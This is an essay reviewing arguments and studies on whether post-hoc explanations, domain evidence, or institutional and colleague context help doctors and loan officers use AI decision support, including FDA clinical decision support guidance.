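Defenders of tested performance know about such groups. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes a 2021 article in which Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam call for validation in as many different populations as possible, and for checks that no marginalised group does disproportionately badly. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose work Buijsman discusses, holds that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without looking inside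 the model.

That works for groups that someone has thought to check and are large enough to measure. But every patient belongs to many groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as smoking or diabetes, make 1,024 combinations, so a test on 10,000 patients includes fewer than ten people per combination on average. If the model is right for nine out of ten patients with a particular combination, its true accuracy for that combination could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

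A post-hoc explanation would not supply the missing figure. At most, it might give a doctor a hint, for instance by attributing the model's output to a blood test that she knows is misleading in the smaller group.

### False understanding

Babic and colleagues think such hints are more likely to mislead. They say a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding". She feels she understands the model better, but the rationale she has learned may have no causal connection to the output. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation for what looks like the same image. After a mistake, an investigator may have to piece together partial explanations of several black-box components.

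Ghassemi and colleagues describe how a heat map can create this false understanding through what Holm calls the interpretability gap. The map marks part of a lung but doesn't show what about that part mattered to the model, so the doctor will probably assume that the model noticed what she did. She then takes the map as confirmation of her own reading.

According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for studying how a model behaves in general but reject them for decisions about a single patient. Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. A blood glucose level is meaningful on its own, unlike a single pixel, so a doctor who learns that the model relied on glucose and body mass index can ask whether that makes sense. This answers only part of the objection, because the explanation still doesn't show how the model combined the two.

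Babic and colleagues do not apply their argument to every decision. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because people competing for treatment are owed clear rules, fixed in advance.

They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model does. Doing this produces something very like a counterfactual explanation by hand. Their case against explanations, like Rudin's, is therefore much stronger against programs that imitate the model than against direct experiments on it.

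### When an accurate model does not improve decisions

Buijsman grants, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but points out that in high-stakes work they usually depend on a person as well as a model. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system that was right 86% of the time scored 53.9%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it.

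A more accurate model can even make decisions worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, and also spent less time on the task.

These results are good evidence that a model's accuracy does not carry over to the decisions of the people who use it, but weaker evidence in favor of explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that experiments with attributions and counterfactuals have found little or no improvement in people's decisions. He answers that the explanations also didn't help people predict the model's outputs, so the experiments show little about how real understanding would affect decisions. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument a case for better explanations than lenders and hospitals now have.

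His other outcome-based reason is that knowing how a model reached a decision helps people correct mistakes. To challenge the reasoning behind a decision, people need to know what it was, and developers can fix a model more precisely if they know why it failed.

Buijsman also collects procedural reasons for giving explanations, which would apply even if explanations made no difference to outcomes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to present their interests, plan around the rules and have mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power over others through AI must give them explanations for that power to be legitimate. A bank could meet some of these demands by publishing its model's purpose and error rates. Applicants could then object to the system as a whole, but someone who was refused a loan still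 would not know why.

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, but the model can stay opaque if its output is not itself the decision or close to it. One health insurer lets a program pay the claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI assistance, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. A sepsis program suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and doctors decide from test results they understand.

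A bank could copy the insurer by approving clear cases automatically and leaving the others to a loan officer who never sees the score. But if she is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the model in 80, as in the earlier example, the bank may lose the model's advantage in the cases where someone could be refused. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque model still leads to better outcomes, there is no outcome-based argument against it. The procedural reasons would then have to justify the loss of accuracy.

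Separating the model from the decision may also hide the model's influence. If the sepsis program never suggests a certain test, the doctor may never order it, and her explanation of the diagnosis will not mention the omission. Buijsman's solution relies on doctors who can still choose tests well without help.

### Approximations that people can work with

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They require only that explanations be useful, and claim that explanations can improve understanding, help doctors make decisions with models, and help doctors justify what they did. On joint decisions, they cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped, and acknowledge others in which explanations made results worse.

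Hatherley and colleagues use "understanding" to mean a working grasp of how the output changes with the input. A doctor who knows that slightly higher blood pressure would move a patient from low to high risk can tell that the result is a close call, even if she knows nothing about the network's weights. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to predict such changes.

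Buijsman cites the same experiment among those in which explanations did little to improve people's reliance on the model or their performance. Both readings can be correct, because someone can learn to predict a model's outputs without learning when they are wrong. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, too, people who could see a simple formula predicted the model's outputs better but did not make better use of the model.

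Hatherley and colleagues argue that something false can still give understanding, quoting the philosopher Andrés Páez on idealised scientific models. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount of gas $n$ through a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still explains why a sealed container may burst when heated.

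The comparison shows that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. It offers less support for the explanations doctors see, because scientists know where the gas law fails. The law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the temperature at which a gas turns to liquid, so engineers use a better equation in those conditions. A doctor usually has no similar guide to when an attribution chart is unreliable. In the earlier credit example, nothing on the chart warned the officer that the missing bar for debt was misleading. Holm accepts that explanations do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it is too early to conclude that they never will.

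### Whether people do any better

Hatherley and colleagues also compare explanations of models with those that experts give of themselves. A consultant's stated reasons often do not match the process that led to her judgement. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them every day. Hatherley and colleagues therefore question why post-hoc explanations should have to meet a higher standard. London concludes instead that, because people explain themselves badly, nobody should insist that models be explainable.

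The comparison with doctors is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculation, since no doctor could give one of her own thinking. But a doctor's reasons can be useful even if they do not describe how she reached her view. If she recommends surgery because a tumour has grown by a centimetre, her colleagues can check the scans and the guidelines, and the reason may be good even if she was really acting on a hunch. A saliency map describes the model and gives no such argument for the decision, so if it is wrong about the model, there is little left to check.

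A consultant also has to defend what she says. Colleagues can ask why the growth matters and remind her of a similar patient she treated differently, and she may change her mind. Once she has given a reason, she is under some pressure to follow it next time. Drawing a saliency map does not change the model, which will assess the next patient the same way whatever the map showed.

Colleagues also have some idea of the mistakes a tired or inexperienced doctor makes, but models can fail in ways nobody expects. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. When a system can make errors this strange, people have reason to ask for more from its explanations than from a colleague's.

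### What an explanation can add to a justification

Hatherley and colleagues concede that an explanation may not justify the model's output. They argue that it can still help a doctor justify her decision when she combines it with other information, such as the model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, and an institutional explanation of who built it and how. In their argument, this other information provides most of the justification, and the explanation adds something specific to the patient.

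That contribution is probably more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Cinà and colleagues describe a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the explanation shows that the model did not treat a laboratory result that worries her as a problem. A saliency map that highlights a ruler lying beside a mole would be a similar warning. A map that highlights the mole is much less informative, because a model can rely on the right part of the image and still get the diagnosis wrong.

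Suppose a model is right for 900 patients in 1,000, and the map falls on the mole in 95% of the cases the model gets right and 85% of those it gets wrong. The map will then fall on the mole 940 times, and the model will be right in 855 of these cases, or 91%, so seeing the map on the mole should raise the doctor's confidence in the model by only one percentage point, from 90%. The map will fall elsewhere 60 times, and the model will be right in 45 of those cases, or 75%. If the doctor alone would be right in 80% of those 60 cases, she should prefer her own judgement in them.

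She can use the map in this way only if she forms her own judgement. Hatherley and colleagues therefore suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds, or commit to a view, before they see the model's advice and its explanation. The benefit also depends on how often the map falls on the mole when the model is right and how often it does so when the model is wrong. A hospital would have to measure both rates for its own model and maps. If the rates were equal, the map would not help the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones, however sensible it looked.

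## The case for adding evidence from the domain

A doctor who suspects that a model has misjudged a mole can study the model's saliency map or order a biopsy. The biopsy would show whether the mole is cancerous, even though it would reveal nothing about the model. Some researchers think software should give decision-makers more evidence from the domain, such as clinical studies or similar cases.

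They argue that facts about a model's workings do not show whether its output is right for a particular patient. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma and a racing heart. One language model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment for her heart rhythm. A perfectly faithful explanation might have attributed this recommendation to her pulse and heart tracing, both good reasons to give adenosine. But the drug can dangerously narrow the airways in people with asthma. A version of the model that could search medical guidelines found this warning and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

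A model can still be useful when outside evidence can show whether its answer is right, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a doctor may never have thought of a rare disease that a model suggests, yet need only one blood test to confirm it.

### How doctors check each other's advice

Yang, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians’ Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, began by studying how clinicians judge suggestions from colleagues. They interviewed nine doctors from a range of specialties and three clinical librarians, according to a Cornell University release on Newswise. When doctors disagreed about what to do, they looked for relevant research and case studies, and weighed each study's quality and how closely it applied to their patient. Many also wanted to know whether the AI tool had been validated in clinical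 trials, which developers typically don't run.

The group had already built a proof of concept, described in *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), to show that software could retrieve literature relevant to a particular decision. The new prototype used GPT-3, an early large language model, to find and summarise studies. It displayed the patient's history and test results on one side of the screen and the AI's suggested diagnosis or treatment on the other, with the studies below, each with a short summary. The aim was to show whether the literature supported the suggestion and whether it applied to this patient.

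Yang and her colleagues built versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Clinicians found the evidence easy to understand and preferred it to an explanation of how the AI works. In Healio's *Q&A* (2023), Yang said that staff in hospitals with few resources thought such tools could be very useful, since large research hospitals sometimes employ librarians to do these searches. Emergency physicians, who had less time to read, wanted one brief summary of all the evidence. Yang warned that such a summary must not miss critical nuances.

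These interviews show that clinicians liked the design, but not whether it helped anyone reject a wrong suggestion. When Healio asked whether doctors could now weigh recommendations better, Yang replied "I think so!" Her reason was that doctors routinely examine trial results, whereas spotting a model's error in a single case can be very hard even for an AI expert. That is a good reason to expect a benefit, but to measure it, researchers would have to count how many right and wrong suggestions clinicians accepted with and without the studies. Yang and colleagues also caution that clinicians could lose skills by relying on the tool.

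### Tools that cite their sources

Language models can now search guidelines and attach a source to each claim, and doctors trust them more when they do. In a 2026 randomised trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians. Splitting a treatment recommendation into separate claims, each linked to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The increase was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional transparency methods.

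More trust is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve it, so it matters how many errors get past the checking. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system of this kind, which works in five steps:

1. A language model retrieves passages from medical guidelines and drafts an answer.
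2. It splits the answer into the smallest claims that make sense on their own, such as that a particular drug is suitable for one type of breast cancer.
3. For each claim, it retrieves the seven most similar passages and labels the claim true or false.
4. It rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It puts the corrected claims back into the answer.

The researchers tested the system on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. Checking improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. When the system called a claim false, it was right 85% of the time, but it caught only 46% of the claims the human evaluator judged wrong. A doctor could therefore see a false claim with a real guideline attached, and would have to read the guideline to find the mistake.

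The people who most need to read the source may be the least likely to do so. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) recorded when participants checked a chatbot's citations and found that those who checked more trusted the answers less. This fits a theory that trusting someone means ceasing to monitor them. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Either way, a person who confidently believes a wrong answer is unlikely to open the source. The study also gave some answers random citations. Trust ratings from participants who checked these were slightly lower than ratings for answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73), but the comparison included only 193 checked questions.

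Yan and colleagues examined both trust and correctness. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks, that required a medical image to answer. The physicians compared OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, with and without tools such as literature search. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases, in 119 of these mainly because it cited literature or guidelines. In 15 of the other 50 cases, the version with tools had found relevant literature but misapplied it.

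The physicians also ranked both versions' final answers alongside those of an older model. The version with tools was right in only 35% of cases. The physicians ranked it first in about 95% of the cases it got right and 24% of those it got wrong. For the version without tools, the figures were 47% and 27%. The physicians were much better at recognising correct answers when the model had tools. But they still ranked 49 wrong answers from the version with tools first, almost a third of its first places.

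These figures are only a rough guide to what the physicians would have done with a patient. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so some of the 49 may have been just the least bad. The study also cannot isolate the effect of citations, because the tools made the model more accurate too.

Chen and Talwalkar describe a clearer improvement in decisions outside medicine, in an experiment where people matched academic papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants' decisions worse, although most of them thought the highlights were helpful. The researchers then marked sentences in the paper that resembled sentences in the reviewer's profile, without trying to explain the model. Participants did better with these highlights than with the explanations or no highlights. This supports the argument for domain evidence,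 though the participants were stand-ins doing a simplified version of the task.

### Using medical knowledge to interpret an explanation

Domain evidence can also help a doctor interpret a post-hoc explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a study of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Their trust could grow when they saw that the features the AI had treated as important matched known disease mechanisms. The AI's help significantly raised their confidence but not their diagnostic accuracy. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in confidence without one is still a warning sign.

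*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a program built to do some of this interpretation. A model predicts a patient's risk of chronic kidney disease, and a post-hoc method identifies the features behind the prediction. A question-answering program then searches diabetes guidelines for passages about those features. If the explanation attributes much of the prediction to high blood pressure, the doctor might see what the guidelines recommend for a patient with high blood pressure and diabetes. Clinicians on Chari's expert panel discussed the clinical value of such context and how it could guide action.

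The guideline passages are domain evidence, but the post-hoc explanation determines which ones the doctor sees. If the explanation wrongly attributes the AI's output to blood pressure instead of a kidney test, the program will retrieve accurate advice about blood pressure and leave out the advice about the kidney test.

### Comparing a patient with confirmed cases

For images, the evidence can be other images. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, object that saliency maps give doctors no way to verify a diagnosis. In their alternative, the AI diagnoses a chest x-ray, and the program then retrieves four x-rays that physicians have confirmed as showing that condition. The doctor compares these with her patient's x-ray. The name "2-factor" refers to two checks: the program must retrieve suitable images, and the doctor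 must see the resemblance.

They tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 x-rays by choosing from 14 options. The x-rays showed a mass or nodule, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Each physician saw three x-rays with no AI help, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional saliency map, and three with the diagnosis and the four confirmed images. The researchers chose the x-rays so that the AI diagnosed two thirds of them correctly, and the last column below combines the results in that proportion.

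| Help given | Physicians right when AI was right | Physicians right when AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confirmed images | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI help | 45% | 24% | 38% |

The confirmed images gave the best results when the AI was right, but their advantage over the diagnosis alone was five percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals were 57% to 81% with the images and 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone. Physicians who had little confidence in their answers seemed to gain more, as they were right about 30% of the time with the images and 15% with the diagnosis alone.

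When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference, probably because the program retrieves images that match the AI's label even when the label is wrong, as the similar-image version of the dermatology interface does. The doctor has to notice that her patient's x-ray is different, and she gets no examples of what else the x-ray might show. The x-rays that the AI got wrong were also hard for the physicians, who were right about only 24% of them without help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether confirmed images would protect a doctor who could have made the right diagnosis herself.

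### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

One remedy is to show evidence for several diagnoses, including those the AI considers less likely. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes that software should usually not recommend an answer at all. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what he thinks is the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision-support software is like Bluster. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

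Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. He draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely possibilities and then look for evidence about each one. Good decision-makers look for evidence against a possibility as well as for it. Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for software that supports this process.

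His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven without indicating which is the most likely. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program shows that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. It also shows that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis, and she makes the final decision.

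Miller suggests several ways to produce such evidence, including a method called weight of evidence. If $h$ is a diagnosis and $e$ is a finding, then

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\text{not }h\mid e)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not }h)}\times\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

The last fraction is the proportion of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the proportion of patients without the disease who have it. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence. Suppose the odds of basal cell carcinoma are 1 to 4, and that 40% of these cancers bleed but only 10% of other lesions do. Bleeding multiplies the odds by four, making them 1 to 1, which raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

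If the 40% and 10% figures come from a published study of skin lesions, they are domain evidence, and a doctor can check the study. If they come from the classifier the program would otherwise have used to recommend a diagnosis, they reflect what that classifier has learned, including its mistakes. The screen could look the same in both cases. Miller expects evaluative AI to use existing explanation methods such as feature importance, so his proposal does not by itself guarantee that the evidence is independent of the model.

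Miller argues for this design but does not test it. In research he cites on a related idea, making people decide before seeing a recommendation slightly reduced overreliance, but it did not significantly improve overall performance, and people disliked the procedure. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his design would probably demand more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent, important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

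### A legal test of independent review

US law already rewards some software for letting doctors check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain clinical software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the latest guidance on this rule from the Food and Drug Administration, which issued it on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

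1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can include a patient's test results, clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

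A program that diagnoses x-rays fails the first condition, no matter how good its comparison images are. Failing a condition leaves a product under the FDA's oversight as a device but does not ban it.

Vendors have some guidance on what independent review requires. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that they state the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. According to an article in the National Law Review, the software should also provide relevant information about the patient, including what is not known. An attribution chart alone would provide little of this information.

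Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth condition, because a doctor making an urgent decision may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would still oversee the same program if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Covington notes that the FDA has not said in general which decisions count as time-critical.

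The 2026 guidance also relaxes the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Miller's worry about fixation applies here, since a doctor who sees one option may not look for others.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a vendor could satisfy it by linking every recommendation to a guideline, even if most doctors never opened the links. Such links greatly increased trust in the trial by Adams and colleagues, so they might make review easier but also make it seem less necessary.

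### Selective, slow or missing evidence

A program that looks for studies to support its own output can often find some. Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a useless treatment, and each has a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance of at least one favourable result is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the program cites only a favourable trial, the doctor will get a false impression of the treatment, even if everything on the screen is accurate.

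Yang and colleagues meant their design to reveal a lack of support too, but the Cornell release describes it as pointing out research "that supports the decision", which would be a very different tool. To avoid finding only supporting research, the search program could search the literature with a neutral question, such as which treatments suit this patient, before it receives the model's answer. A hospital could also test the tool by giving it recommendations known to be wrong and checking whether it finds the evidence against them.

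Reading evidence also takes time, and more evidence is not always better. In 21 of the 50 cases in which physicians in Yan and colleagues' study rejected the reasoning of the version with tools, the model had repeatedly searched or criticised itself without making progress. The physicians found the text unreliable and slow to read. A short summary would be quicker to read, but a doctor with no time to open the studies could not tell whether it had left out something important.

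For some patients, there is little published evidence to find. *Artificial intelligence's contribution to biomedical literature search* tested ChatGPT on several kinds of search, including niche topics with limited information. Its answers had problems with consistency, accuracy and relevance, which add-on tools reduced but did not remove. Even a perfect search may find no study of patients with a rare combination of diseases. A lack of published support also does not show that a model is wrong, because its output may reflect a real pattern that nobody has studied.

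The difficulty is greater in lending and criminal justice. A loan officer has no clinical trial to consult on whether a particular applicant will repay. Research on borrowers gives default rates for groups, and the credit model already estimates something similar from its own data. Comparable cases have the same limit, since defaults by ten similar borrowers do not show that this applicant will default.

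The officer can still check facts about the applicant. A payslip might show that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and a letter from her employer might show that a temporary job has become permanent. Such evidence cannot confirm a prediction about the next two years, but it can show that the model was given false information. Glenn Rodríguez's clean disciplinary record similarly gave him grounds to dispute one of the answers on his COMPAS form.

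## The case for adding context about the people behind the system

Some researchers think decision-makers need context about how a system was tested and used at least as much as an account of the model's calculation. Some of that context has to come from the people who built, tested and deployed the system. A payslip can show that the bank recorded an applicant's income wrongly, but not whether anyone tested the credit model on people with irregular incomes, which somebody at the bank or its vendor should know. Other context has to come from colleagues who have already acted on the system's outputs. For example, a loan officer may know that the model misjudges seasonal workers, because she has overruled it for them before.

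### What an institution can explain

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors need an institutional explanation from the people responsible for a system. It should cover:

- what the designers meant the system to do, and which values guided them
- how doctors took part in the design, and whether the system made them more reliable in real clinics
- which patients it may not suit, and what the designers are still unsure about
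- when someone will audit it again, and perhaps replace it

Many of the clinicians Yang and colleagues interviewed also wanted some of this context, since they asked whether a tool had been through clinical trials.

A doctor who knows that a melanoma-detecting network learned from labelled photographs, mostly of light-skinned people, knows roughly how it works and when to distrust it, without any post-hoc explanation. Theunissen and Browning point out that a dermatologist would defend her own reliability in much the same way, by describing her training and the kinds of skin she knows best.

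They also claim that accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations are useful to doctors only if an institutional explanation supports them. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which patients accept a surgical consent form only because they already trust medicine, with its long training, licensing and peer oversight.

The claim is convincing for accuracy scores. Google built a system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many images were blurred or off centre, and the system often could not read them, which made extra work for nurses. The score was correct, but a clinic needed to know what kind of images it was measured on.

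Theunissen and Browning return to the pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk to discuss post-hoc explanations. A feature attribution would have correctly named asthma as the main reason for the rating, but the doctors would have been just as puzzled. They needed to know that the low predicted risk depended on the intensive care that patients with asthma usually received.

Theunissen and Browning's claim holds better when an explanation supports an output than when it casts doubt on one. If a saliency map highlights a ruler instead of the mole, that is a reason to doubt the output no matter who built the model. But a sensible-looking map supports the output only if someone has tested both the model and the map.

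An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was defensible when doctors had little else to guide them. But they think that eight months later, after the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, hospitals should no longer have relied on it without an independent test.

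They also describe a friend who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Staff told her that a system predicted another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and pressed her to agree. They could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it predicted best or when anyone had last evaluated it. The answers would have helped her judge how much weight to give the prediction, though they would not have settled whether another round was worth the misery.

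### Why the rules are what they are

A loan officer might understand exactly how a model uses an applicant's data and still wonder why anyone built it that way. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually judge a model's rules by intuition. This works when the reasons are obviously good or obviously bad. But machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, and intuition is a poor guide to those. They therefore want developers to record the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its outputs.

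Suppose three lenders use the same model to predict whether applicants will default. One refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. Another, a credit union, sends applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The third, a predatory lender, looks for people in neglected communities who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk justifies. An attribution chart for a given applicant would look the same at all three, so seeing the difference requires a record of what each lender does with the prediction.

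According to Selbst and Barocas, the makers of the secret risk score COMPAS designed it to identify people who would need more social services after leaving prison, but courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. A judge could not learn this from the formula, even if it were published. If she knew, she could ask whether anyone had validated the score for pretrial detention decisions.

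Selbst and Barocas also imagine a credit model that uses social media data and refuses black applicants more often than others. In court, a lawyer asks the engineer why those data matter, and she can only say that they predict default. Design records might show that her team had tested the model with and without the data and found that including them narrowed the racial gap. They might instead show that more intuitive features would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect, which is a weaker defence. Either record would give the court something to assess besides how odd the data seem.

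Companies may not want to publish records that reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas suggest that some could stay private until a regulator or a lawsuit requires their release. That would help a court examine the system, but a loan officer deciding about an applicant would not see the records and needs a short version. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* used two short formats, Model Card and Model Facts, to prompt discussion with clinicians and AI experts about what users should know.

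The applicant needs different information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists a "responsibility explanation" as one of six types of explanation in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* The organisation should tell people who is accountable at each stage, from design to the final decision, and name any outside suppliers. It should also say how to ask for a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. It can give contact details for a team instead of a named person. Even if a bank buys its model from a vendor, the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* gives the bank the main responsibility for making sure the system can produce an explanation.

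The ICO's *What explaining AI means for your organisation* describes the guidance as advice on good practice, not a statutory code. A responsibility explanation does not show that a refusal was correct. But if a bank has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, a contact address for a reviewer with the power to change the decision may help the applicant more than a bar chart.

### What colleagues know

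People who use a system every day learn things about it that its designers never wrote down. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) propose showing this knowledge beside the model's output, an approach they call social transparency. In workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, they settled on four pieces of information to show: who received the system's earlier advice, what they did with it, when, and why.

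They then interviewed 29 people. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others worked on systems for cybersecurity or health care. Each played a salesperson setting a price for software. An imagined AI tool recommended $100 and showed a feature attribution listing factors such as costs and sales targets. The participants named a price and rated their confidence out of ten. Next they saw how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, followed by records of three colleagues' decisions. Each record gave the colleague's name, photograph and job title, whether they had accepted the recommendation, whether the sale had succeeded, the date, and a comment giving their reasons.

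After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from about $111 to $74. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. The records contained information that no attribution could have shown, because the model never had the data. One comment described the effect of the pandemic. Another record showed that a director had sold below cost to keep a customer, and participants concluded that the company valued relationships and would tolerate a steep discount. They also learned whom to call for more details. Some became more confident in their own judgement and less confident in the AI.

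Participants from other fields saw similar uses. Security analysts said new colleagues pass on every alert because they are afraid to dismiss one, and one team already kept its own timeline of false alarms. A designer of cancer software compared the records to tumour board discussions. Family doctors in *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners* also said they would welcome a way to talk to colleagues through decision support software.

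The interviews cannot show that $74 was a better price than $111, because the sale was imagined and had no right price. Ehsan and colleagues present them as a first exploration of the idea, not a test of it. The standard deviation of the prices also fell from about $57 to $16. This would happen if everyone had learned the same useful facts, or if everyone had copied the same three people.

For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had received AI-assisted decisions, mostly about job applications. The interviewees were already using other people as evidence about AI, and those people influenced their trust more than the system's features did. Interviewees spoke of trusting the team that built the system, other users, and the employer or lender who used it on them. Many said certification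 would increase their trust, but several added that this depended on who issued the certificate.

The study had only 14 interviewees, recruited partly through friends and colleagues, so it can't show how common these views are. Some of the developers thought it important to be open about how their teams worked, but none of the people affected by decisions mentioned this as a reason for trust, which raises doubts about whether institutional explanations would reassure the public.

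Professionals also don't seem ready to trade explanations of the model for context about people. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a survey in Romania, respondents wanted institutional oversight and a traceable record of decisions, but 87.8% also said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify.

### A sepsis alert

Suppose a woman had a hip replacement yesterday, and a program now warns that she may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A feature attribution lists her fast pulse and high white cell count as the main factors. Her doctor had already seen both. They can be signs of sepsis, but they are also common after an operation, and the attribution doesn't show whether the model accounts for that.

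Now suppose the hospital adds an institutional explanation. The vendor developed the program on patients who had not had surgery. The hospital's own team audited it four months ago and found that one alert in four was correct overall, but only 10 of 200 were correct among patients in their first two days after surgery. The hospital set the program to give many false alarms so that it would miss fewer cases. It intended an alert to prompt an examination, not antibiotic treatment.

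The screen also shows what colleagues did with the last eight alerts of this kind on the ward. Each time, the doctor examined the patient, repeated the blood tests and held back antibiotics, and none of the patients had sepsis. In a comment, one doctor explains that during the operation her patient had received a steroid to prevent nausea, and that steroids raise the white cell count.

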